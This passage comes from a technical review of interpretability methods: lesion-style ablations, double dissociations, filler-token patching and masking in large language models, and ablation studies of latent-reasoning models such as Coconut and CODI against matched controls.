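The last ratio is how likely the theories were, relative to each other, before the result. The middle ratio is how much the result should change this. In Plunkett and Bandelow's experiment, two randomly chosen damaged networks would form a double dissociation between regular and irregular verbs about 1.3 times in a million. A double dissociation is evidence for separate routes if two damaged networks with separate routes would form one more often than that. To find out, somebody would have to damage a two-route network in the same way. Even if the result favoured separate routes, other evidence for a single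 route could outweigh it.

This seems right to the extent that the critics have only shown that other explanations are possible. But it also means a double dissociation can't support one explanation over another that predicts it equally well.

### Correlated damage

Even if a dissociation is real, researchers can attribute it to the wrong place. Strokes damage the areas that particular blood vessels supply, so they tend to damage some parts of the brain together. If one of those parts is necessary for a task, the others will look necessary too.

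Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured the size of this error using scans of 581 strokes. They picked one small location in the brain and pretended that only damage there caused some impairment. They labelled each patient as impaired or not, ran the standard analysis, and compared the location it identified with the one they had picked. They repeated this for 90,469 locations and found an average error of 15.7 mm, enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. The errors mostly followed the blood vessels, and studying more patients doesn't help because their strokes follow the same vessels.

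The errors can be worse when a function depends on two areas. Mah and colleagues simulated an impairment that damage to either of two areas, one frontal and one parietal, would usually cause. The standard analysis pointed to a third area, in the temporal lobe. A method that analyzed damage across the whole brain at once identified the correct two.

An experimenter can create the same problem by always overwriting dots in blocks. Suppose a row has 20 dots, only the last one matters, and the experimenter tries every block of ten adjacent dots. The only block that lowers accuracy is dots 11–20, so the important position seems to be around dot 15 or 16. Unlike a neurologist, the experimenter can avoid this by overwriting a random set of dots in each run and estimating the effects of all 20 together.

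Some of the damage will still be correlated, because damage to early dots spreads to later ones unless the experimenter holds the later dots at their normal values.

### Choosing two tasks and two groups of dots

The two tasks should use the same prompt up to the end of the dots. For example, the prompt could state that the question will be about an atomic number and that element A is tungsten and element B is carbon, continue with fifty dots, and end with either "Atomic number of A:" or "Atomic number of B:". Activations at each position depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the dots are identical in both tasks, and overwriting them removes the same information. If the full question came before the dots, the model might use the same dot for a different computation in each task.

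To choose the two groups of dots, the experimenter could use the logit lens on some practice questions, as Brauer and colleagues did, to see where each atomic number appears. The groups should be the same size and shouldn't overlap.

The tasks also need to be equally difficult. The model may recall carbon's atomic number much more reliably than tungsten's, so each pair of elements should appear in both orders. Otherwise, overwriting could seem to affect only A just because the facts about A are harder to recall. Using both orders doesn't remove every difference, because the information about A always comes first in the input. Accuracy without ablation should therefore also be similar for the two tasks.

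The experimenter should match not only accuracy but also the margins between the right answer and the best wrong one. In Bullinaria's networks, an output counts as correct if it passes a threshold. Items well past the threshold survive more damage than items just past it, even though both are correct before the damage.

Trying several amounts of damage also helps. Bullinaria trained a network on regular and irregular items that varied in frequency. Performance on common irregular items and rare regular items declined at different rates, and the two curves crossed, so which seemed more robust depended on the amount of damage. An experimenter who overwrites two dots in one group and ten in the other might find a double dissociation for the same reason. This explanation is less likely if the pattern appears whether the experimenter overwrites two, three or five dots in each group.

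### Random positions as a control

Overwriting *any* five dots might lower accuracy, for example by disturbing an attention sink. The experimenter should therefore compare each chosen group with many random groups of the same size, using the same layers and kind of replacement. The random groups should be at similar distances from the answer, and if the chosen dots are adjacent, the random ones should be too. If overwriting dots 11–15 lowers accuracy on A by 60 points and overwriting random groups lowers it by 2 on average, the effect depends on which dots are overwritten and not only on how many.

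Random groups also show how unusual the result is. A row of fifty dots contains more than two million possible groups of five. Searching them for the most dramatic pair could easily turn up a double dissociation by luck, as in Plunkett and Bandelow's thousands of damaged networks. As with the choice of filler, researchers can avoid this by choosing the groups on one set of questions and testing them on another.

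Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a random control in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, a study of six language models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. They removed weights rather than overwriting positions, but the same logic applies. They fine-tuned each model separately on English, Chinese and French books and estimated the importance of each weight by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients during training. They then set selected weights to zero. One lesion removed the 1% of weights most important across all three languages, which they call the core. Three others each removed the 1% most specific to one language.

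Cui and colleagues then tested how well the models' activations could predict brain activity in 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual activity by 60% on average. They compared the models without the core to models missing random weights, to separate the effect of losing the core from that of losing weights in general.

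This control can't fully explain why the core matters. In one model, removing the core raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, so the model could hardly predict text. Its activations may have stopped matching brain activity only because the model had stopped working. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing different proportions of the weights and comparing lesions that do equal damage to the model's language ability.

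The language-specific lesions are better matched, because each removes the same share of weights and leaves the model mostly working. Each lesion also serves as a control for the others. In the model that Cui and colleagues use as an example, removing the weights for one language reduced the predictions most for native speakers of that language. This dissociation between the three languages is only partial, because the English and French lesions each affected both English and French speakers more than Chinese speakers. Cui and colleagues conclude that the specialised weights belong to a largely shared system.

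For dots, the equivalent of their suggestion would be a second control, in which the experimenter overwrites other dots until overall accuracy falls by the same amount. If overwriting dots 11–15 affects task A but not task B, while the control affects both equally, the result is unlikely to reflect general disruption.

A random baseline has to match the claim it tests. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, disrupted layers of a model that can name pictures and used its errors to predict which brain areas would be damaged in a person who made the same errors. In 67% of the picture-naming conditions, these predictions matched the brain damage of patients with similar errors better than chance, judged by comparison with randomly chosen patients. This baseline is suitable for testing whether the model's errors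 resemble those of particular patients, but not whether one layer matters more than another.

### Two stored facts produce the same pattern

Suppose the experimenter does all this and finds a perfect double dissociation:

| Dots overwritten | Atomic number of A | Atomic number of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Dots 11–15 | 30% | 90% |
| Dots 31–35 | 90% | 30% |
| Five other dots (average of many random groups) | 88% | 88% |

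Neither task difficulty nor general disruption can easily explain these results. The model uses something at dots 11–15 to answer questions about A, and something at dots 31–35 to answer questions about B. But the model might have looked up the atomic numbers at the dots, or it might only have copied "tungsten" to one group and "carbon" to the other and done the lookup at the answer position. Overwriting the dots would produce the same table in both cases, so the result shouldn't change our view of whether the model used the dots for storage or computation. Transplanting the two addends separately, as Brauer and colleagues did, has the same limitation if it is used only to test whether different dots hold different information.

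Shallice described a similar case in human vision. Of two patients with different blind spots, one might see at 9 degrees from the centre of the visual field but not at 15, and the other at 15 but not at 9. This is a double dissociation, but the same kinds of cells do the same work at both angles, on different parts of the image. A transformer likewise applies the same weights at every position, including every dot. A double dissociation between two groups of dots is therefore much better evidence that they hold different information than that they perform different operations.

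The experimenter can learn a little more by choosing tasks that use the same fact in different ways, such as ending the prompt with either "Name of A:" or "Atomic number of A:". If overwriting one group of dots affects only the name and overwriting another affects only the number, the second group probably holds something other than a plain copy of the name, such as the number 74. But the model may have looked up the number at the word "tungsten". Even if the lookup happened at the dots, they may have displaced computation from elsewhere rather than added any.

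## Swapping contents and cutting attention at filler positions

Two studies from 2026 intervened on filler positions in large models, and their results seem to conflict. Brauer and colleagues copied the contents of the dots from DeepSeek V3's run on one question into its run on another, and the model's answer shifted towards its answer to the first question. Baherwani and colleagues blocked all attention from the filler to the question in Qwen3-235B, and the filler still helped just as much on one multiplication task.

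### What the dots contain

Brauer and colleagues' prompts have a label, "Filler:", between the question and the dots. With or without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 gives roughly 70–90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples. The rest goes to the question and the filler, mostly to the dots when they are present. In the middle layers, the dots give 5–12% of their attention to the question, and in layer 40 the later dots give 19–23% to earlier ones. Information can therefore travel from the question to the answer through one or more dots.

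To find out what travels, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position. They looked only at number tokens and counted how often the highest-scoring number was exactly right. For sums of two atomic numbers, with ten dots, each value was easiest to read here:

| Value | Position and layer | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | "Filler:" label, layer 50 | 78.7% |
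| Second atomic number | A dot, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | Answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so later layers can still move a number that appears at a dot in layer 51 to the answer position. The sum is clearest at the answer position, which suggests the model does the addition there.

When the model gets such a question wrong, both atomic numbers are usually readable at the filler, but the sum usually is not. The sum is among the five strongest numbers for 44.3% of right answers and only 7.3% of wrong ones. Retrieving both numbers at the filler is evidently not enough for a right answer.

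The systems of equations are more revealing, because the model has to compute every intermediate value. In the earlier example, bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21, and the question asks for 2cad − 29. For questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the table shows how often each value was among the five strongest numbers in the combined readings from all filler positions.

| Value | In the example | Among the five strongest |
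|---|---|---|
| Number given in the prompt | bec = 50 | 22% |
| First product | 2bec = 100 | 42% |
| Middle variable | cad = 79 | 95% |
| Second product | 2cad = 158 | 86% |
| Answer | 129 | 65% |

The number 50 is the hardest to read from the dots, but it should be the easiest if the model had only copied the prompt's numbers there. The dots therefore hold computed results. As a check, the researchers scored each list of numbers against the values from a different question, and the figure for every value dropped below 2%.

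This doesn't show where the model computed the results. The line that defines cad comes before the question, so the model could compute 79 at the end of that line and copy it to the dots later. The weak reading for 50 fits this explanation. But the combined readings cover only the second half of the layers, where the logit lens is more reliable, and the model may have used 50 at the dots in the first half. The last two values, 158 and 129, depend on the final expression, so the model must compute them at the last few tokens of the question or later.

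### Transplants between questions

The model may not use a value in its answer even if the value is readable. To test whether the model uses what the dots contain, Brauer and colleagues replaced the keys and values at the filler positions in one question with those from another. They reported these experiments only for DeepSeek V3, not for Kimi K2.

For questions that add a number to one fact, the test used 500 pairs with the same added number but different facts. It measured where the donor's answer ranked among the roughly 129,000 tokens the model could produce next. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11, and the model gave it outright in 13% of cases. For the equations, the test used 409 pairs with the same arithmetic but different values of the middle variable. The donor's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, and the model gave it in 6.4% of cases.

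They also tested particular positions, using the earlier pairs of element questions, which differ in only one element. With 50 dots, they transplanted either the whole filler region or only part of it. They counted a position as holding an atomic number if the logit lens showed that number there in more than 15% of correctly answered questions.

| Element that differs | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Donor's answer given |
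|---|---|---|---|
| First | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| | The 12 that hold its number | 65 | 4.4% |
| | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| Second | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| | The 16 that hold its number | 49 | 1.1% |
| | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

Transplanting 12 positions had 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53. This is good evidence that the logit lens finds positions that matter to the answer. Like a double dissociation, though, it doesn't show that those positions perform different operations.

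The changes in rank might come from disturbance alone, because a transplant that only made the model less certain would raise the rank of many wrong numbers, including the donor's answer. Swapping the 41 other positions is a weak control, because their contents probably differ little between donor and target, so the swap disturbs little. A better control would check that the answer to a third question doesn't also rise in rank. The complete swaps are harder to explain by disturbance, since the model could have given many other wrong numbers.

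### Why complete swaps are rare

The dots don't fully control the answer. Li got a much stronger result with the order-cancellation rules. When the later prompt positions held the opposite conclusion, the models' answers matched it almost every time, even though the status in the prompt contradicted it.

One reason for the difference may be that the answer position in DeepSeek V3 still attends directly to the question. Another may be that the model sometimes gets the donor question wrong. Among the one-fact pairs where it got the donor question right and the target question wrong, the swap rate rose to 22%.

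The procedure may also have weakened the effect. Brauer and colleagues describe running both prompts, inserting the donor's keys and values into the target's cache, and generating the next token. If they didn't recompute the tokens between the dots and the answer, such as the word "Answer", those tokens still carried any information from the original dots, and the low swap rates would understate the dots' role. Similarly, when Li updated an order's status, later tokens kept the old conclusion.

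In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) copied the cache in both directions between ordinary models and versions of them fine-tuned to behave differently. They tested separately whether the fine-tuned cache was *sufficient* to produce the new behaviour in the original model and whether the fine-tuned model *relied on* it. Both were true for a habit of replying in German, but neither was for extracting records in JSON format. In one Llama model trained to write out its reasoning even when told not to, the cache was sufficient but the fine-tuned model didn't rely on it.

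For the equations, the donor's dots were enough to produce the donor's answer despite the target's question in 6.4% of cases, the complete swaps. The model stopped giving the target's answer in 34.7% of cases, which measures how often it relied on the dots. In the other 65%, it gave the same answer with another problem's numbers at the dots.

We can't tell from the number of changed answers whether the uplift survived. Suppose accuracy on these pairs was 61% before the transplant, the best figure for the full task with filler. If all the changes made right answers wrong, accuracy fell to about 26%, below the 31% without filler. If right and wrong answers changed equally often, and none of the changes produced a right answer, accuracy fell only to about 40%, and some of the uplift remained. Brauer and colleagues give ranks and swap rates but not accuracy after the transplant, which would be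 the most useful figure for distinguishing the explanations.

### Copying from the question

Like resampling in the invented example, the transplants show that a purely generic effect can't explain why the answers changed. But they can't show whether the cause is storage, displaced computation or added computation.

Earlier work on factual recall gives a reason to take copying seriously. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They blocked the last position from attending to the subject's name, a few neighbouring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. By those layers, the name's last token already held a lot of information about the subject. When they read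 that token's activations through the output layer, close to half of the top fifty tokens were associated with the subject.

On this account, early MLP layers gather facts at the name, and attention heads at a later position pick out the one needed to answer the question. Many of those heads also encode associations between subjects and facts in their weights. The lookup of tungsten's atomic number could therefore begin at the word "tungsten" and finish at a dot, when attention heads there read from that word.

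Facts can also spread to other positions before the answer position attends to them. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) blocked attention to the subject's name from most of the words that state what the prompt asks about. The correct fact then ranked lower in what later attention heads extracted from those words, so some of the information about it normally moves there from the name.

The first atomic number is easiest to read at the "Filler:" label, directly after the question. This could support either view, because a copied value would naturally arrive there, but it is also the first position where the model could do extra work. Brauer and colleagues also read the end of the question in runs without filler, where both atomic numbers were only weakly visible. This is slight evidence against copying from the question's last tokens, but we can infer little from it about copying from the elements'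 names, or about values in a form that the logit lens can't read.

### Patching between kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues asked why some kinds of filler help more than others. Qwen3-235B had to count the variables in a piece of code, with ten solved examples and 100 filler tokens. Animal names helped a lot on this task and Fibonacci numbers helped little. The researchers took activations from a run with animal names and patched them into a run with Fibonacci numbers, across the whole filler region and at one layer at a time. They measured

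recovery = (patched accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy) / (animal accuracy − Fibonacci accuracy).

In the 94-layer model, recovery was 0.95 at layer 0, 1.14 at layer 30, 0.54 at layer 50 and −0.13 at layer 70. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers, though they note that early activations may only steer later computation. The high recovery at layer 0 is weak evidence for this, because recovery there should be nearly complete under any of the four explanations. Activations at layer 0 contain little beyond each token's identity, so overwriting them is almost the same as typing animal names into the prompt, and the remaining layers then run as they would with animal names.

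The decline in later layers is more informative. Patching at layer 30 helps, but patching at layer 70 does not. By then, later positions have already attended to the Fibonacci filler for 70 layers. This suggests that between about layers 30 and 70, later positions probably take in most of whatever makes animal names better.

None of this shows whether the filler holds anything about the code. This patch changed the kind of filler, so it tested what makes one kind better than another, which could be a generic effect. The transplants in DeepSeek V3 tested for question-specific content by keeping the filler the same and changing the question.

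The researchers also averaged the activations across the filler and trained linear probes to predict the correct count, with chance at 20%. At layer 75, the probes reached 70.0% with animal names, 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers and 56.0% without filler. The correct count was therefore easier to decode with the more helpful filler. But longer pieces of code probably contain more variables, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting code length. The researchers also caution that the model may not use the information the probes detect.

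The order of the filler also mattered. Fifty animal names followed by fifty Fibonacci numbers kept most of the benefit of animal names alone, while the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone. As with scrambled filler, the effect depends on more than the number of positions.

### Filler that can't read the question

The masking experiments used four-digit multiplication instead of counting variables. In the most important one, Qwen3-235B received no solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 upwards. Accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with it, and 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler from attending to any earlier text.

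Under this mask, the filler tokens can attend only to themselves and one another. Their activations are therefore the same for every question, apart from any differences in position numbers. These activations can't contain the numbers to multiply or a partial product. If the remaining 3.4-point gain is real, it must be a generic effect.

It is a small gain to build on. With 1,000 questions and accuracy around 60%, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The paired questions make the comparison more precise than this suggests, but the researchers sampled the model's answers at random, which adds variation. A separate set of runs helps, because it includes the same mask and several narrower ones:

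| Filler and examples | What the filler can't read | No filler | Filler | Filler with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, no examples | All earlier text | 41.8% | 47.2% | 48.8% |
| | The question | 42.1% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| | Other filler | 42.0% | 50.8% | 48.1% |
| | The system prompt | 40.2% | 48.7% | 47.9% |
| Random numbers, ten examples | All earlier text | 64.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% |
| | The question | 63.9% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
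| | The solved examples | 64.0% | 67.6% | 66.1% |
| | The system prompt | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.2% |

The gain again persists when the filler positions can't attend to any earlier text, both without examples and with ten, which makes a generic effect considerably more credible than the first run does alone. But accuracy without filler or examples is 40–42% here, compared with 57.3% in the first run, so something in the setup must have differed. The four unmasked runs with counting also range from 47.2% to 50.8%, although the rows should differ only in their mask, so differences of one or two points between masks mean very little. For instance, hiding only the system prompt from the random numbers seems to remove their benefit, but hiding all earlier text, including the system prompt, doesn't.

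In the first set of runs, filler did not improve accuracy when the model was given ten solved examples. Accuracy was 70.3% without filler, 69.8% with digits of pi and 67.9% with counting. Both kinds of filler still raised the log-probability that the model gave to the right answer. Because log-probability can rise while the model solves fewer problems, its rise in the runs without examples adds little evidence beyond the accuracy figures.

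Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from redistributed attention or changes in position. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) describes another possible mechanism. It traces the benefits of long strings of meaningless tokens, such as repeated punctuation, mainly to the first layer, where the tokens rescale and shift the attention output and fewer MLP activations are close to zero. A method that redistributes activations similarly without adding tokens also improved reasoning. This shows that a generic effect can help with reasoning tasks, but not that the same mechanism operates when Qwen3 multiplies.

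### Why the two results can both be right

The experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Brauer and colleagues put the filler in the user's message, gave five solved examples and used tasks with intermediate values that a single token can name. Baherwani and colleagues put it in the model's own reply and gave no examples in the main masking run. Four-digit multiplication involves many partial products and carries, which are unlikely to all show up as single numbers. The uplift was 30 points on the equations and under four in the main masking run.

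Both results could hold in the same model on the same task if the dots combine storage with a generic benefit, as in the mixture described earlier. In DeepSeek V3, the large gain on the equations and the computed values at the dots make added computation a more plausible explanation. But the transplants don't test that explanation, and the DeepSeek study reports no masking experiment. In Qwen3, the masking experiments cover only multiplication, not counting variables, the task on which all seventeen kinds of filler helped.

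### Proposed test: block the dots from the question layer by layer

The most useful next experiment would apply the masking test to DeepSeek V3 on the systems of equations, hiding the definitions and the question from both the "Filler:" label and the dots. If accuracy stayed near 61%, the uplift would be generic. If it fell to about 31%, the uplift would depend on information about the problem reaching the filler, provided the mask didn't disrupt the model in some other way.

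That condition needs its own controls. Mamidanna and colleagues tried several ways of keeping tokens in Llama-3-8B from sharing information in the early layers. When each token could attend only to itself and the first token of the prompt, the model got none of the sums right. With the averages described earlier, it kept almost all of its accuracy. The mask had also removed general information, such as the fact that the prompt was an arithmetic problem. They also found that blocking attention to the first token badly damaged performance, so the dots should still be able to attend to it.

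For the equations, the dots could attend to an averaged version of the problem, with the same layout but no particular numbers. If accuracy fell under the plain mask but not with the averaged problem, the mask itself would have caused the drop. The prompts also contain irrelevant definitions, so another control is to block the dots from attending to those lines, which removes a similar amount of text but nothing the answer depends on.

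If the full mask removed the uplift, the experimenter could apply it to limited ranges of layers to find out what information the dots take from the problem. Suppose 79 first becomes available in layer 25, at the line that defines cad. The experimenter lets the dots attend to the problem only in layers 0–20. If 79 still appears at the dots, the model must have computed it there from earlier information, because there was no finished value to copy. If 79 appears only when the dots can attend to the problem after layer 25, the model is probably copying it.

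Finding layer 25 is difficult because the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and may miss a value that is present in a form it can't decode. A trained probe would help, and the remainder when cad is divided by 7 would again be a safer target than cad itself. The experimenter could also transplant activations at the definition line, one layer at a time, to find the layer where they begin to carry the value.

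The experimenter should also block several neighbouring layers together, as Geva and colleagues did, because blocking a single layer may have no effect if the dots can read the same information in the next one. But this depends on the model. In Llama-3-8B, stopping the last token from reading the others in layer 15 alone caused a large drop in performance on every arithmetic task that Mamidanna and colleagues tried.

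### Proposed test: transplant operands and results separately

The transplants on the equations copied everything at the dots at once, including the values 79, 158 and 129, so any of these could have changed the answer. Choosing donors that change one value and preserve another would show which values the answer position uses.

The target is again cad = 79 with the question 2cad − 29, whose answer is 129. One donor keeps cad at 79 but asks for 3cad − 40, which is 197. The other has cad = 69 and asks for 3cad − 78, which is also 129. After a transplant, the target's answer should depend on what the answer position takes from the dots:

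| Taken from the dots | Donor with the same cad | Donor with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 129 | 129 |
| cad | 129 | 2 × 69 − 29 = 109 |
| The product | 237 − 29 = 208 | 207 − 29 = 178 |
| The final answer | 197 | 129 |

The experimenter needs both donors to separate all four possibilities. They would also have to recompute every token after the dots, so that the word "Answer" doesn't supply values from the original run. Real results would probably be a mixture, with some answers that fit none of the rows.

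An answer of 197 would still not prove that the model had finished the calculation at the dots. The dots might hold 79, 3 and 40, and the model might do the arithmetic at the answer position. Layers can again help distinguish these cases, because the model can copy a finished answer in a late layer but needs the separate numbers early enough to combine them. In Llama-3-8B, the last token reads the numbers in layers 15 and 16, and the answer becomes clearly readable at that token around layer 24. For DeepSeek V3, the experimenter could transplant only the dots' keys and values from the last few layers. If the answer still changed to 197, the dots probably held the finished result.

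One could use the same donors only at selected positions, such as those where 158 is readable. Random groups of the same size are an important comparison. In three models, Li found that eight well-chosen positions carried 74–79% of the decision, while eight random ones carried at most 3.5%. But in a replication with other model families, the chosen positions carried 95% and the random ones 48%. Without the random groups, the 95% would look much more specific to the chosen positions than it was.

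Both tests show where the model does the calculation, but it might have done the same calculation elsewhere without the dots. To find out whether filler adds computation or only moves it, the experimenter should run each question several times with and without filler, since some answers change by chance, and pick out the questions the model reliably solves only with filler. It would be strong evidence of added computation if cutting the dots off early enough to stop the model computing 79 there made it fail these questions again, while it still solved most of the questions it can solve without filler.

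## Latent reasoning models: ablation against matched controls

Fixed filler gives an ordinary transformer more width but no more depth. Latent reasoning models gain depth too, because they feed their own hidden states back in as inputs. Many are also small enough that researchers can train a second model without this feedback and compare its performance, which is impractical with DeepSeek V3.

### How Coconut and CODI feed thoughts back

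Most ablation studies of latent reasoning use one of two training methods, Coconut and CODI. In both, the model has a few latent thoughts between the question and the answer. After it reads the question, its last-layer hidden state becomes the input at the next position, where a token's embedding would normally go. The model runs all its layers on that input, and the resulting hidden state becomes the input after that:

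hₜ = F(question, e₁, …, eₜ) and eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here F is the transformer, hₜ is its last-layer output at the latest position, and g either leaves the vector unchanged or applies a learned transformation. With six thoughts, information in GPT-2 small can pass through the 12 layers seven times, or 84 layers in all, compared with only 12 layers when the thoughts are replaced by six dots.

Coconut starts from a model that writes out its reasoning. According to *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026), stage k of its curriculum replaces the first k written steps with latent thoughts, and training scores the model only on the remaining text. CODI trains without stages. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) explains that the same weights process each problem twice, once with full written reasoning and once with a few latent thoughts. Training pulls the hidden state next to the answer in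 the second run towards its counterpart in the first.

A model may not benefit from all its depth. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that Coconut's accuracy stayed between 31% and 34% whether it was trained with 6 thoughts or 21.

### Patterns that also appear in the controls

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 small on two tasks. In the graph task, ProsQA, the model reads statements such as "Every dax is a wug" and has to follow a chain of them to the right conclusion. The arithmetic task, GSM8K, is a set of school maths problems.

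Coconut and CODI were compared with two controls. The *pause control* has Coconut's format and curriculum, but its thought positions receive fixed, learned vectors instead of hidden states, so it has the extra positions without the extra depth. The *mixed-stage control* keeps the hidden-state feedback but changes the curriculum so that 30% of training updates come from stages other than the current one.

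Coconut's inventors suggested that its thoughts carry out something like a breadth-first search, holding several paths at once and gradually settling on the right one. Aswal and colleagues tested this by interrupting the model after each thought, adding the word "Every" and checking which concept it ranked highest among the candidates at that depth. In Coconut, the top-ranked concept led to the target in 65% of cases after one thought and 93% after four. In the pause control, the figures were 65% and 97%, so the pattern doesn't require feedback. The mixed-stage control, which does have feedback, showed the opposite trend, falling from 91% to 71%.

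CODI's thoughts were claimed to serve as a scratchpad for intermediate results. The logit lens finds such results at every other thought position in 70–75% of the arithmetic problems, and almost never at the positions between. But averaged over all positions, it finds them more often in the pause control (62%) than in CODI (42%), although the pause control solved far fewer problems.

Readable numbers were an even worse guide in a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B. The lens found intermediate results at only 9% of the mixed-stage control's thought positions, yet that control was the most accurate of the latent models. The lens found them at 31% of positions in the original Llama, which had no training on latent thoughts.

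The pause control may still compute real intermediate results in parallel, as DeepSeek V3 may do at its dots. The control's results show only that these patterns aren't evidence of the feedback mechanism.

### Removing all the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed every thought from the trained GPT-2 models and tested them again:

| Model | Graph task | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
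|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Pause control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Mixed-stage control | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut doesn't need its continuous thoughts for the graph task, which agrees with the earlier result from *The Illusion of Superposition?*. It may still use them when they are present, since self-repair can hide the effect of removing them.

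On arithmetic, Coconut solved 391 of the 1,319 problems only with its thoughts and 21 only without them. The mixed-stage control, which has the same architecture, did better without thoughts, solving 184 problems only without them and 74 only with them. Removing thoughts also changes the format of the prompt, so Coconut's result doesn't establish that most of its reasoning happens in the thoughts. By the end of its curriculum, Coconut has been training on prompts that contain thoughts, so a prompt without any is unfamiliar. The mixed-stage control probably did better on such prompts because its training continued to include examples from other stages.

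Those examples may also explain why the control improved. The curriculum begins with problems that have no thoughts and a fully written solution. If the control kept training on some of these, it may write out the steps when a prompt has no thoughts. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 model that Aswal and colleagues trained on written reasoning. Checking the length of the control's answers would show whether it wrote out the steps.

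The improvement did not recur in Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the thoughts lowered the mixed-stage control's arithmetic accuracy slightly, from 51.7% to 49.4%. The pause control's accuracy fell from 26.8% to 3.9%, a slightly larger drop than Coconut's. The pause control never had any feedback, so a large drop after removal is not evidence that a model relied on feedback.

### Causal tracing and graded influence

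To test whether the thoughts are sufficient to restore an answer, Aswal and colleagues used *causal tracing*, which copies activations from a clean run into a corrupted one. Here the corrupted run was on a problem with a different answer. They restored the clean activations at chosen positions in one layer and calculated

recovery = 1 − D(clean, restored) / D(clean, corrupted).

D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ, averaged over the tokens of the answer. If D is 10 for the corrupted run and 4 after the restoration, recovery is 0.6. A recovery of 1 means the restoration fully brought back the clean predictions, and a negative recovery means it moved the predictions further from the clean ones.

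On the graph task, restoring the question's positions recovered most of the clean predictions, while restoring the thoughts recovered almost none. On arithmetic, in Coconut, CODI and the mixed-stage control, restoring all the thoughts together worked better than restoring the question. Restoring individual thoughts had small effects.

These arithmetic thoughts must therefore carry information about the particular problem, which rules out a purely generic effect. But they might only store numbers copied from the question. Thoughts can also influence answers without improving them, since the mixed-stage control's thoughts strongly influence its answers even though it solves more problems without them.

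In Llama, restoring the thoughts worked well only for CODI. It had little effect in Coconut or the pause control, although both had lost much of their accuracy when the thoughts were removed. These two models may need something at the thought positions but not much problem-specific content, or the answer may depend on the thoughts and the question together.

Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree, so the useful question is how strongly they affect the answer and through which part of the vector, not whether the model uses them at all. To locate this influence, they found the directions in each thought to which the model's loss was most sensitive. Removing these directions lowered accuracy on arithmetic, while removing the same number of random directions did not.

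On the graph task, removing the sensitive directions made no difference, but amplifying them changed many more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random ones. The amplification result is weaker evidence that these directions have a small influence in normal use, because the researchers multiplied the signal by up to 100, which can push a thought far outside its usual range. They acknowledge that such interventions may produce unnatural states.

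### Thoughts from another question

The other studies disagree about how much the contents of latent thoughts matter. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (*Do Latent Tokens Think?*, 2025) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on logic problems, with either written reasoning or five Coconut thoughts. They then swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. In Llama 3 8B, swapping written reasoning cut accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%, while swapping latent thoughts left it at 61%. Across the four models, swapping changed 53–75% of answers with written reasoning and 8–23% with latent thoughts.

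In another test, they pushed activations along a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. With Llama 3 8B, this had the intended effect on the response in 50% of cases when applied to written reasoning and 5% when applied to latent thoughts. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the rates were 12% for written reasoning and 10% for latent thoughts.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that latent thoughts are placeholders and that Coconut relies on shortcuts in the data. Swapping thoughts between questions gives good evidence that they contributed little on MMLU. But many MMLU questions test knowledge, whereas the models had learned to use thoughts on logic problems. The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven, because swapped text can state another question's answer outright.

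*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. Removing all latent thoughts changed 10.7% of answers. Replacing them with a full set from another problem changed only 2.5%, compared with 95% for written reasoning. Yet the paper describes latent thoughts as faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps, and the early ones as "causal hubs".

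Part of the researchers' evidence for hubs is that fewer answers change when the early thoughts stay in place. But keeping only the first thought still changed 8.7% of answers, so it made a difference of only two percentage points. Editing an early thought in a direction chosen to favour the correct answer had a larger effect, changing 21.5% or 24.1% of answers depending on the method. These edits show that an early thought can steer the answer, but they are weaker evidence that it normally does, because the researchers chose the direction for its effect.

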